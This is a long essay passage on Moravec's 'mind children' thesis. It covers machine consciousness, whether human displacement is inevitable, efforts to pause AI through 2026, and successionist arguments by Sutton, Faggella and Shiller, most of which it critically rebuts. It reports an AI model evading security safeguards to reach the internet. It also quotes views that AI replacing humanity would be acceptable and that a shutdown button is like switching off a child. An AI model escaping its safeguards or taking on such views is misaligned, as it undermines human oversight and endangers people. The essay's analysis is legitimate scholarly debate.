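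Moravec answered that every interpretation is real in its own right, including the one a mind makes of itself. This view faces an objection from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. A table could assign a meaning to each tick of a clock, so that the first means "sees a red apple", the second "wants it" and the third "picks it up". With a long enough table, the clock encodes a person's whole life, and so does a rock. One might reply that the table supplies all the meaning, and that a real mind would have reacted differently to a pear. Moravec thought a bigger table could cover the pear too, and accepted that rocks have minds under some interpretation that we can't find.

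*Interpretations, subjectivity* (Moravec, 1999) quotes the computer engineer Wei Dai, who objected that there is a fact about what it feels like to be someone, even if nobody else knows it. In *Dr. Moravec's Cabinet of Wonders*, Holt (1998) asked why anyone should bother to turn the universe into mind if it already is mind. Under Moravec's theory, our successors are certain to be conscious, but so is a washing machine, so the theory gives us no reason to prefer one successor to another.

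### Successors without experience

If Searle is right and the machines feel nothing, they could still run the companies and settle space, so succession in the sense of dominance would go ahead. Penrose described this outcome as consciousness surrendering to rule by "insentient robots". Bostrom feared that competition might remove consciousness from minds that once had it, but these machines would never have been conscious.

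If the machines were not conscious, the mind-children argument would be much less comforting. They might preserve every symphony and play them all correctly without experiencing the music. They could have goals, in the sense that they reliably steer towards certain results, and some of those goals might match ours. But much of what people hope to pass on, such as the pleasure of music or company, has to be felt by someone.

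How bad it would be for the robots to lack consciousness depends on whether humans are still around. On the welfare path, people would go on enjoying their lives while unconscious companies did the work. That would also remove a worry about Moravec's plan to keep robot companies in bondage, since no conscious being would be in bondage. But if the machines then replaced the humans, nobody would be left to enjoy anything.

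Mass uploading is the most dangerous case because, if the uploads weren't conscious, nobody could tell from their behaviour. Each upload would talk like the original and recommend the operation to friends. Moravec asked Platt how anyone could prove that a machine which seems conscious and says it is conscious isn't. He meant the question to favour the machines, but a person deciding whether to have the operation would find it just as hard to prove that the upload would be conscious.

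### Research in 2025 and 2026

Language models have made Moravec's question harder to use as a test. Their training text is full of people describing their inner lives, so a model can produce such descriptions whether or not it has an inner life.

Some researchers therefore look at how the systems work. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2025) use scientific theories of consciousness to derive indicators to look for in AI systems. On the global workspace theory, for example, information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once, and researchers can check whether an AI does something similar. The more indicators a system has, the more seriously they think we should take the possibility that it is conscious. But many of these theories assume that the right computation is enough for consciousness,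 so the indicators won't persuade anyone who agrees with Searle.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested something close to Moravec's self-attribution in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He inserted the activity pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. The best models detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Unlike Searle's printed sentence, these reports depended on what was happening inside the machine. Lindsey didn't take them as evidence that the models feel anything.

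The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a position closer to Searle's in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). He argues that consciousness probably depends on being alive, including the body's constant work of keeping itself going. If so, faster computers and better programs won't produce conscious successors, though machines much more like living things might. As of late 2026, researchers have not agreed on a test of whether he is right.

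## Is the displacement of humans inevitable?

Moravec thought people could not choose to stop building their machine successors. In 1995 he told Platt that people like himself were "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder", and he compared progress to natural evolution, which happens to people whether they like it or not. At a Stanford symposium five years later, he said the possibility of stopping was "essentially zero". He recalled the slogan "automate, emigrate, or evaporate" from the late 1980s, when Japanese competitors were driving older American industries out of business.

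The argument runs as follows:

1. Each small gain in automation pays whoever adopts it.
2. Firms and states that decline it lose to those that accept it.
3. No authority can bind them all.
4. The process therefore continues until machines have taken humanity's place.

### What competition explains

The slogan is roughly true of firms. A factory that spends more than its rivals to make the same product eventually closes. But a country that turns down a profitable machine usually gets rich more slowly. Suppose two equal economies grow for 50 years, one by 2 percent a year and the other by 3 percent. The slower one ends up about 40 percent smaller than its neighbour, but still 2.7 times its original size. It disappears only if the neighbour uses its advantage to conquer it or buy it up.

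Some groups refuse much of modern technology and still thrive. The Amish of North America, for example, have doubled in number about every 20 years. They can do this because they live in a country that protects their farms, and Moravec's retired humans would also need a protector.

The conclusion also mixes three claims: that automation will continue, that machines will surpass people, and that machines will displace humans. Competition is a good reason to expect more automation. It also leads to machines that surpass people if every step is profitable and engineers never get stuck. That was a large assumption in 1995, but it looks much safer after AI's recent progress in mathematics.

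Companies replace clerks with programs because the programs are cheaper, but that doesn't show that humans will lose their place. A tax that every company pays puts none of them at a disadvantage, so competition between them doesn't explain why people would lose the power to levy it. Moravec's argument requires some companies either to escape the tax and overpower those that pay it, or to persuade voters to give it up. Either may well happen, but "automate or evaporate" is not evidence that it will. Moravec's own odds of 50 percent or more also seem inconsistent with the image of a rolling boulder, which suggests that displacement is inevitable.

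He also told Platt that nobody would force progress on anyone. People would decide whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then whether to upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that claims to be conscious. These are real choices about robots, but none of them is a choice about whether humanity should hand over the Earth. A person who would vote against that might still buy a robot to clean the house.

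### Joy's case for giving up research

Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, accepted much of the forecast and concluded that people should stop developing the technologies behind it. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for *Wired*, Joy (2000) traced his alarm to a hotel bar in the autumn of 1998, where he heard Kurzweil and Searle arguing about whether people would turn into robots. Kurzweil gave him part of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Kaczynski predicted that people would come to depend on machines so heavily that switching them off would amount to suicide. Joy considered him criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

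In *Robot*, Hans Moravec compared humans to the marsupials of South America, most of which disappeared after a land bridge let in competitors from the north. He wrote that in a completely free market, robot industries would bid up the price of matter, energy and space until humans couldn't afford to live.

Joy called Moravec's prediction that robots would displace humans "a textbook dystopia". But in the passage Joy quoted, Moravec also wrote that markets aren't completely free, and that taxes on robot industry could support people in style, "perhaps for a long while". Whether competition from robots would drive humans extinct therefore depends on what governments do. Moravec's comparison with South American marsupials, most of which died out after placental mammals arrived from the north, is also imperfect, since opossums are marsupials that spread north from South America and now live as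 far away as Canada.

Joy's own argument was about self-replication. Nuclear weapons required rare materials and large facilities, but he thought genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would require little more than knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He also noted that the danger would build up through small advances, each sensible by itself. Moravec described the same process, but Joy, unlike him, thought people could still avoid being displaced.

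Bill Joy rejected building defences because a shield strong enough to stop runaway nanomachines might attack the living world. The only realistic alternative he saw was "relinquishment", which meant limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. Inspectors would have to check companies the way they check for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale. Scientists would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

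The danger Joy describes makes his remedy, relinquishment, harder to carry out. If a small group with ordinary equipment can build something catastrophic, inspectors have to watch nearly everyone. Moravec started from the same premise and concluded that relinquishment was hopeless.

Brown and Duguid, two writers on technology and society, replied to Joy by recalling the futurists of the 1950s who expected every house to have its own nuclear generator. Household reactors never made economic sense, so no treaty was needed to prevent them. A technological trend can also end because the next step is unprofitable.

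### The Stanford symposium

On April 1, 2000, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter held a symposium at Stanford on the question "Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?" Foresight Institute's *Controversial "Spiritual Robots" Debate now Online* lists the speakers as Hofstadter, Joy, Kurzweil, Moravec, Merkle, the computer scientists John Holland and John Koza, *Wired*'s Kevin Kelly, and the astronomer Frank Drake. An eyewitness report, Ceptual Institute's *Will Spiritual Robots Replace Humanity by 2100?* (2000), puts the audience at 700 to 800. Hofstadter told the audience he had stacked the panel because he didn't want another debate about whether AI could be conscious. The speakers' optimism is therefore poor evidence of what experts in general believed.

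Joy repeated his case for relinquishment. Moravec first answered that societies develop something like an immune system. Knowledge of how to make dynamite is everywhere, he said, and anyone can make a fertiliser bomb, but society has found ways to cope with the occasional attack. If somebody released an engineered disease, he argued, it might do considerable damage, but then a thousand times more people would work on stopping it than had worked on creating it.

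This is reassuring about human terrorists but much less so about machines. A thousand people may not be enough against an opponent that thinks a million times faster. An immune system also learns from infections that the body survives. Holland came close to this point when he compared the situation to the Manhattan Project and recommended organizations to regulate the technology and discuss its dangers. According to an attendee's notes in Ceptual Institute's *Robo-Souls ... more* (2000), he thought it was most important to avoid mistakes from which nobody can recover.

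Moravec's second answer was that nobody could stop these technologies, because people can develop them on a small scale without special materials. He also thought the rewards were too tempting, since a company that makes one process slightly better grows at the expense of another. This fits awkwardly with his first answer, because a world that can find a thousand defenders for every attacker can presumably find some inspectors beforehand. His argument requires people to cooperate very well after a disaster but hardly at all before one, though there is some historical precedent for this.

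Merkle gave three more reasons against relinquishment: without research, people wouldn't know what they were talking about, bad actors would get the technology anyway, and the technology could save lives. According to Slashdot's *Summary Of Symposium On Spiritual Machines*, Joy then asked him whether biological weapons favour attack or defence, and Merkle said he wasn't sure. The eyewitness remembered the question as one about nanotechnology. It was the right question to ask about either technology, because an immune system works only where defence can keep up with attack.

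Kurzweil mocked Joy by reading out an invented press release in which Joy gave up all work on hardware and software. About half an hour later, Kurzweil conceded that developing everything at full speed would be naive. Kelly thought people would become freer and share the future with many kinds of intelligence rather than be replaced.

### Technologies that states held back

Joy's best evidence was biological weapons. The United States unilaterally gave up developing them, and an international ban followed in 1972. Joy explained that such weapons are very hard to create but easy to copy, so a country that develops them may end up arming its enemies. A 1993 treaty banned chemical weapons too.

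The Soviet Union signed the 1972 ban on biological weapons and then secretly ran a programme to make them that employed tens of thousands of people. This supports Moravec's view that no authority can bind everyone. But the United States stayed out of the race and was no weaker for it, because it still had nuclear weapons and biological weapons would have added little. That counts against his claim that those who decline to compete will lose.

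Human cloning is a similar case. Hardly anyone stood to make much money from it. Dozens of countries have banned it since scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned child.

The chemicals that damaged the ozone layer are a harder test, because companies were selling them at a profit for use in refrigerators and spray cans. Nearly every country agreed to phase them out under a treaty signed in 1987. Governments can therefore restrict a profitable technology almost everywhere, but in this case manufacturers had substitutes to sell. AI that can do anyone's job has no obvious substitute, although specialised programs might provide some of the benefits with less danger.

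The attempt to control nuclear weapons is the clearest failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. The United Nations never adopted it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later. Joy thought newer technologies would be even harder to control, because inspectors could detect nuclear tests and tell military work from commercial work fairly easily.

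States have restrained technologies mostly when they lost little by doing so or had a substitute. This disproves the claim that nobody can ever stop a technology, but it is weaker evidence that states could restrain AI, where each improvement can be worth billions.

### Attempts to slow AI

In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. The leading companies carried on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, wrote that a pause had made little sense then, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He now thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

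One of Moravec's reasons for thinking that nobody could stop now looks weak. The most advanced AI models do need special materials, namely huge data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, two researchers describe a plan to use this dependence to pause development for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and make only chips that run existing ones. Governments would also have to deal with the training chips already installed, but they would have far fewer places to inspect than Joy imagined.

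The obstacle so far has been political. According to Nautilus, the United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and other lawmakers presented a bill to ban superintelligence permanently (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Six days later President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The terms were to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves", in Basu's summary (2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

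Companies have slowed down a little on their own. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and reached the internet. In November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. The company's smaller experiments continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), so it will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

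These pauses show that a company can hold back for a while without going out of business. How long depends on its lead, and Amodei says the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a 13-week lead could delay twice by six weeks and still be a week ahead, but a third such delay would put it behind.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research into more capable ones. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Such a rule would matter most if AI began to improve itself very quickly. If each model is developed using the previous one, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time, and a 90-day wait allows four. These limits would rule out a runaway of the kind Vinge described within a month or two, as long as everyone obeyed them.

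In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first. He wants to slow down without losing the lead, so his plan accepts Moravec's premise that those who opt out will lose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* goes further in one respect by arguing for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Amodei's company, Anthropic, and OpenAI would both benefit from rules that also held back their rivals, which is a reason to read their proposals carefully but isn't evidence that they are wrong.

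### Resignation among the builders

Some people working on AI think it is already too late to prevent the displacement of humans. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a conversation with an employee of a large AI company who said that superintelligence "cannot" be stopped now. He spoke casually, as if this were a natural process, and expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying.

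Ruxandra Teslo reports that such views are common in San Francisco, but she had been living there for only three weeks, and she bases the claim on people she met, not on a survey. She doesn't name the employee. She also points out that working on a technology doesn't make people especially good at predicting its effect on society.

Believing that displacement is inevitable can help bring it about. Suppose six companies are considering a pause. Each gains 10 points if all six pause, loses 5 if it pauses while any other carries on, and gets nothing if it carries on. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all five others pause is more than one in three. If a company thinks each of the others is 80 percent likely to pause, independently of the rest, that chance is about 33 percent, just below the threshold, so it carries on. At 85 percent, the chance is 44 percent, so it pauses. A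 small drop in the companies' confidence in one another can therefore prevent a pause that all six would have preferred.

If a company could do best by racing ahead while the others paused, more trust would not be enough. The companies would need a law that bound them all, and across borders that would require a treaty or something close to Bostrom's singleton. So far, the United States and China have only taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

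## Would succession be a good outcome?

A company may keep building AI because it expects its rivals to, even if it dreads the outcome. Moravec, by contrast, told Platt that machines would eventually want the Earth for themselves, and he welcomed the whole prospect, mostly for reasons that began as complaints about being human.

### Moravec's reasons and his early critics

Moravec said the human form clearly wasn't designed for a scientist. In his view, people need unnatural training to do science, and they live just long enough to start figuring things out before their brains deteriorate. He argued that evolution fitted us for small tribes, but we live among millions of strangers and learn our jobs the way circus animals learn tricks. He thought most people would starve if humanity gave up its technology, so he wanted to change people and build "robot children" suited to modern conditions.

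These complaints are mainly reasons to improve people's lives. A scientist with a failing memory would like a better memory and another fifty years of life, and having a robot take over the laboratory provides neither. The complaints support succession only if the scientist can become the robot, which depends on the disputed claim that an upload is the same person as the original.

Moravec also argued that humans would sooner or later face a disaster they could not survive, such as an ice age, an unstable Sun, an incurable disease or a large comet, but that beings who had changed themselves fundamentally could. Machines could certainly survive an impact that killed every human. But if machines had already replaced humanity, humans would still be extinct. There is also plenty of time, because a mammal species typically lasts about a million years, which puts the natural risk of extinction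 at roughly 1 in 10,000 per century. Dangers that people create, such as engineered diseases, may be much greater. They are a better reason to settle space soon, though the settlers could be human.

Moravec also found human life repetitive. He said people had surely played out most of the interesting scenarios already, and asked whether anyone wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera". He thought greater minds would have far more interesting stories. Platt suspected that everyday life bored Moravec. He was judging human life as a spectator would, but a child who learns to ride a bicycle doesn't enjoy it less because a billion others have done it. Moravec's complaint is also hard to reconcile with his expectation that the machines would find human history interesting enough to replay many times.

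Penrose twice used the word "horrific" in his review of *Mind Children*, and another reviewer, Poovan Murugesan, accused Moravec of "irresponsible optimism". Platt reports that Joseph Weizenbaum, a retired MIT computer scientist whose family had fled Nazi Germany, called the book as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, but doesn't give Weizenbaum's reasons. The comparison is unfair as a description of the book, because Moravec called for nobody's death and named no enemies. It makes more sense as a warning that a book can do harm by teaching readers to see the disappearance of a whole population as progress. Moravec did see the disappearance of humanity, including himself, as progress.

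### From Moravec to the "worthy successor"

Richard Sutton is the best-known scientist to welcome succession today. He shared computing's Turing Award in 2025 for his work on reinforcement learning, in which machines learn from rewards. In a 2023 talk, *AI Succession*, he said people should not resist being succeeded. In the abstract of a later talk, *The future of AI*, he calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe and says people should embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

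In September 2025, Sutton gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel four reasons for thinking succession inevitable: nobody runs the world, researchers will find out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will end up with the resources and power. These are reasons to expect succession, but a doctor can be certain that a patient will die without being glad of it. Sutton needs a further argument to justify pride in succession.

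Sutton gave his view in an essay by David Price for The Wall Street Journal in October 2025, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length. He compared AIs to children and asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity. Sutton answered that human DNA was not sacred. If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

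Sutton's comparison with children proves less than he wants. Parents cannot switch their children off, but the police can arrest a grown-up child who turns violent, and hardly anyone thinks this shows a lack of parental pride. The phrase "holding the universe back" is also hard to interpret, because empty space loses nothing if people stay. The phrase has to mean that other beings could have better lives in our place, and that claim needs an argument.

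Google's co-founder Larry Page reportedly held a similar view before Sutton's talk. In the physicist Max Tegmark's recollection, repeated in Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, Page argued at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of speciesism, or prejudice in favour of one's own species. The story comes from people who heard the argument, so it is weak evidence of Page's reasons.

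Musk often calls humanity a "biological bootloader" for digital superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger program. He used the phrase in an April 2025 post, which Труд's *Мъск* (2025) reproduces, and again in early 2026, according to The News' *Elon Musk* (2026). He seems to mean it as a forecast rather than an endorsement of succession. In October 2026 he told the biographer Walter Isaacson that he couldn't imagine humans staying in control once there was a million times more digital intelligence than biological intelligence, and that he hoped the AI would be nice to us, as Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia artificial* (2026) reported. Sam Altman used the same metaphor in 2017 for a fate to avoid. In a blog post that The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* quotes, he wrote that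 people could either be the bootloader and fade away or work out how to merge with the machines.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, champions the idea of a "worthy successor", an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take over. Moravec used the phrase in 1993, but it is ordinary enough that Faggella could have arrived at it independently. His link with Sutton is easier to document, since he interviewed Sutton for a podcast series on the subject. Faggella subtitled the episode, *Richard Sutton*, "Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place".

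Faggella held a Worthy Successor symposium in San Francisco in June 2025 and another at the New York Academy of Sciences that September. The journalist Sigal Samuel attended the New York meeting and described it in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). The guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that influence American AI policy. Brad Carson, a former congressman, said he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing, and Faggella told him this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with that. Afterwards, a researcher from a large AI company told Samuel it would be okay if no humans survived, because AIs had learned from human text and the human spirit would in some sense live on.

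In his talk, Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it. If AI could carry the flame much further, he asked, shouldn't we let it? Futurism objects that successionists treat humans as expendable while assuming that conscious beings matter greatly. These views are compatible, because someone can value consciousness without caring which species has it. But lighting a second torch doesn't put out the first, so Faggella's metaphor supports adding artificial minds but gives no reason to remove human ones.

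### How many people want it

Nobody seems to have surveyed AI researchers on whether they would welcome humanity's replacement. Price called welcoming it a niche position. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier told him that few people hold this view but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". Lanier had often heard researchers say at dinners and parties that people with children become excessively committed to the human species.

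A claim that 5 to 10 percent of people in AI development favor succession circulates online. It seems to come from the AI researcher Andrew Critch's recollection of his conversations about extinction, which is very weak evidence. If he had talked to 200 people, 5 percent would be only ten, and people with shocking opinions are easier to remember. The figure also includes people who merely find extinction by AI acceptable. Attendance at Faggella's meetings is no better a measure of support, since Carson attended too. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* offers an explanation of why such ideas appeal to AI developers, but doesn't estimate how many hold them.

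Many more people might accept machines making the important decisions while humans live on. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger thezvi quotes a November 2026 Axios report about the view that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Axios reported that executives at other AI companies were attacking this view, which they described as common inside Anthropic. Amodei denied that he wanted people to give up their free will.

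### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller made the most careful case for replacing humanity in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, doesn't rely on cosmic evolution or on machines being our children. His argument has five steps:

1. People will be able to make artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
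2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our worst traits, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. If we can make life much better for those who come after us without giving up much ourselves, we should do so, even if different people exist as a result.
4. Land, energy and materials are finite, and would support better lives if they went to artificial people.
5. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, so the cost to us would be low.

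He concludes that once such beings are possible, we should engineer our own extinction, but he rules out force and suicide. Each generation could be smaller than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial offspring for company. If every couple had one child, eight billion people would take about 33 generations, or close to a thousand years, to dwindle to one. This gradual decline is very different from the takeover Moravec described to Platt.

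The third step is the argument's main moral claim, and Shiller defends it with a puzzle about future people. If our generation burns all the coal it likes, that changes who meets whom and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who is born. Someone born into a ruined climate in 2200 can't complain that a better policy would have helped her, because under that policy she would never have existed. Most of us still think burning the coal is wrong. Shiller infers that we object to choosing a worse-off population over a better-off one, even when the choice makes no particular person worse off. If so, we should also have a reason to choose a better-off population over one like ours.

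He argues that it would be awkward to count only the harms. Almost any policy with large effects on the far future will make some things worse, so if benefits couldn't make up for harms, we could hardly do anything.

To illustrate the fourth step, suppose a valley can support either 1,000 humans whose lives each score 5 on some scale of well-being, or 10,000 artificial people whose lives each score 8. Total well-being is 5,000 for the humans and 80,000 for the artificial people, and the average is 5 and 8, so the artificial population is better on either measure.

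Shiller answers several objections. Some people think hardship gives life depth, but he replies that designers could include whatever hardships help, and that it would be an astonishing coincidence if humans already had the right amount of misery. Another objection is that medicine might perfect humans instead. He thinks starting afresh would probably be easier, and points out that even perfect humans would need farmland. He adds that designers could provide more variety than humans do, and that a few small communities of humans would preserve the species if it has value in itself.

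These are good replies if the first two steps are true. Shiller admits that a sceptic can reasonably deny that we could ever know an artificial mind was conscious. In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should eradicate all animal life on Earth for the same purpose. Many readers will take that as a sign that the argument has gone wrong, and Shiller writes that it may also refute its own assumptions.

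### Consent and the people who decline

When Platt asked about the rights of people who don't love progress, Moravec said, a little impatiently, that they would "get used to it" and should enjoy being very rich. His answer doesn't address the objection of someone who doesn't want to lose the planet.

Shiller's ban on force is a much better answer, though it makes his plan nearly impossible to carry out. Suppose 99 percent of people agree to have no children, while the other 1 percent, about 80 million people, keep having them. If each couple in that group and among their descendants raises three children, the group grows by half each generation and reaches about ten billion after 12 generations. Voluntary extinction therefore requires almost everyone to keep agreeing to it for centuries. Shiller says he wouldn't bar anyone from having children, so in practice he is recommending a smaller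 human population, with extinction only if nobody objects.

Living people have interests in what comes after them, even though a successionist can correctly reply that no generation gets to choose who follows it and that humans who are never born can't complain. People plant trees, write wills and fund research that will bring benefits long after they die. If they want humanity to continue, they lose something by its extinction even if they die in comfort, and Shiller's principle applies only when the living lose little.

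Artificial offspring might satisfy part of that wish. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that our lives have more meaning if human-like lives continue after we die, and that beings we construct could help provide that continuity. But his argument supports only creating such beings, which people can do without ending the human line.

Consent would also be hard to recognise. Moravec imagined a household robot that explains why something its owner wants isn't what the owner should do, "because it loves you". If someone voted to hand over the Earth after thirty years with such a robot, we couldn't tell from the vote whether they had grown wiser or only been worn down.

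### Favouring one's own kind

Samuel objects that value is always value to someone, and that humans are valuable to humans. The philosopher Bernard Williams defended a similar view. He imagined fair-minded aliens who know far more than we do and conclude that the world would be better without us. Williams thought the natural question was "Which side are you on?" and that anyone who sided with the aliens because their reasoning was impartial would have misunderstood the situation.

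Partiality is a normal part of morality. A father who saves his own daughter from a fire before saving two strangers isn't a bigot, although he would be wrong to steal the strangers' kidneys for her. Similarly, people may be entitled to keep their own habitat without being entitled to torture conscious machines or forbid them to exist. This seems enough to answer Page's charge of speciesism, which applies to people who think machine suffering wouldn't count, but not to people who don't want humanity to die out.

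In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson argues that evolved creatures are wary of rivals who exist alongside them but indulge their descendants, even very different ones. He uses "descendant" in the Darwinian sense, to mean any future thing that inherits our tendencies because of us. By that definition, AIs that absorb human culture are our descendants, and he considers them especially worthy ones because they inherit so much.

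Hanson admits that pebbles a person kicks down a hill are also descendants in this sense, though not very valuable ones. The definition describes what selection tends to preserve, which doesn't settle whom we should love, just as explaining why people like sugar doesn't give them a reason to eat more of it. The first superhuman AIs would also compete with living humans for jobs and power, so they would be rivals as well as descendants.

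A better reply to partiality is that loyalty to family and friends doesn't easily extend to the distant future. Most people feel little for whoever will be alive in 10,000 years, human or not, and the humans alive then may share hardly any of our values. Also, if everyone may favour their own side without an impartial justification, AI developers may favour their creations and the AIs may favour themselves, so the partiality that gives humans a reason to resist replacement gives nobody else a reason to help them.

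### Minds and values that nobody can check

Suppose we are unsure whether the successors would be conscious. In the earlier example, an artificial life scores 8 if it is conscious and 0 otherwise. The expected total in the valley is therefore 80,000 times the chance of consciousness, which exceeds the humans' 5,000 whenever that chance is more than about 6 percent. A successionist who compares expected totals can therefore favor succession despite a great deal of doubt that the successors would be conscious.

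But following the calculation means accepting a 94 percent chance of an empty world in exchange for a 6 percent chance of a splendid one. Many people would refuse that bet, especially if they could study the question further first. The calculation also assumes that the population must be all human or all machine. If humans stayed in the valley and artificial people settled elsewhere, being wrong about whether the artificial people were conscious would waste resources but would not end all experience.

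Critics raise similar doubts about values. Successionists often say that complexity or intelligence is what matters, or in Faggella's case a quantity he calls "potentia". Critics reply that pursuing any of these as the only goal could lead to bad outcomes. By one standard mathematical definition, a string of random digits is as complex as a string can be, so maximizing complexity could mean filling the universe with random digits, which nobody wants. Critics also compare the successionist to someone who learns that you like a forest's greenness, birdsong and smell, and offers you a plastic forest with more of each, which may still lack something you valued.

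Even given that example, a forest with taller trees, more species and no ticks might well be better than most of today's, and the same may be true of minds. The danger is in replacing everything according to a list before anyone knows what the list leaves out. Shiller can define his artificial people as having excellent lives, but engineers would have to work from a description of an excellent life, and they could repeat its mistakes in billions of copies.

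### A decision that cannot be undone

If people keep the Earth for now, they or their descendants can still hand it over later, but a handover can't be reversed once humans have died out. In a future that lasts a billion years, a delay of 1,000 years uses up only a millionth of the time, so waiting is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of a permanent mistake by more than one in a million.

Successionists can answer that waiting is also dangerous. A war or an engineered disease might destroy humanity before it has produced any successor. Careless builders might produce one first while careful builders hesitate. Human rule could also become permanently cruel, for instance if people kept vast numbers of conscious machines in misery because they found them useful. That last danger is serious, and the way humans treat farm animals is not reassuring. But laws to protect conscious machines would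 address it more directly than human extinction would. The risk from careless builders is a reason to slow everyone down, if possible, since a rushed successor is less likely to be a worthy one.

Shiller's fourth step also looks weaker if the successors can leave the Earth. He writes about dividing one planet's resources, but artificial people could have more than 99 percent of the planets' matter and still leave the Earth to humans. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would still want the successors to have the Earth, because its matter could support a great many good artificial lives. Shiller's own principle is less demanding. It applies when a sacrifice greatly improves the future, and adding the Earth would increase the successors' material by only about a fifth of one percent.

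## Readings by historians, scholars of religion and critics of ideology

Historians and other critics have asked why people wrote these scenarios and why so many engineers found them appealing. These questions are separate from whether the arguments are sound. The critics have traced the scenarios to Christianity, a mistaken idea of information, an ideology with roots in eugenics, and the discomfort of building something dangerous.

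### A religious inheritance

The historian David Noble argued in *The Religion of Technology* (1997) that Western engineers have been pursuing salvation for about a thousand years. He meant this "literally and historically", as quoted in *Algorithms Who Art in Apps, Hallowed Be Thy Code*. According to Stalder's review, also titled *The Religion of Technology*, Noble begins in the ninth century with the philosopher John Scotus Erigena, who taught that practising the mechanical arts could restore some of the godlike knowledge Adam had lost. Noble traces this hope through medieval brotherhoods and Francis Bacon to nuclear weapons, spaceflight, AI and genetic engineering. Some of his best evidence comes from the space programme. After landing on the Moon, Buzz Aldrin asked Mission Control for radio silence and took communion.

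Noble's chapter on AI, "The Immortal Mind", covers Moravec along with George Boole, Alan Turing and Minsky. He quotes Moravec's remark that "with enough dispersed copies, our permanent death would be unlikely". Noble concludes that such technologies have failed to meet basic human needs because they were never really meant to, and calls the faith behind them a menace.

This fits uploading well but fits the welfare path badly, since that path is mostly about profits, taxes and pensions.

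In Metanexus' *Review of David F. Nobles' "The Religion of Technology"*, Michael Barnes suspects that Noble has cause and effect backwards. He argues that people wanted better tools anyway and, in a Christian society, had to show that their work was godly. He points out that the horse collar and the spread of windmills came before Joachim of Fiore, a twelfth-century abbot who expected knowledge to increase as the end of the world approached. But Noble's account starts with Erigena, about three centuries before Europe had windmills. Barnes's better objection is that Noble never shows what proportion of engineers connected their work with religion.

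Gerrie (2005), in *Techno-Eschatology*, finds Noble's scholarship sound but his sample one-sided, because he leaves out Christians who distrusted technology, from Augustine to the Mennonites. A sample of enthusiasts can't show what most people in the West believe. This objection matters less for Moravec, who was an enthusiast, so Noble could be right about him even if he is wrong about engineers in general.

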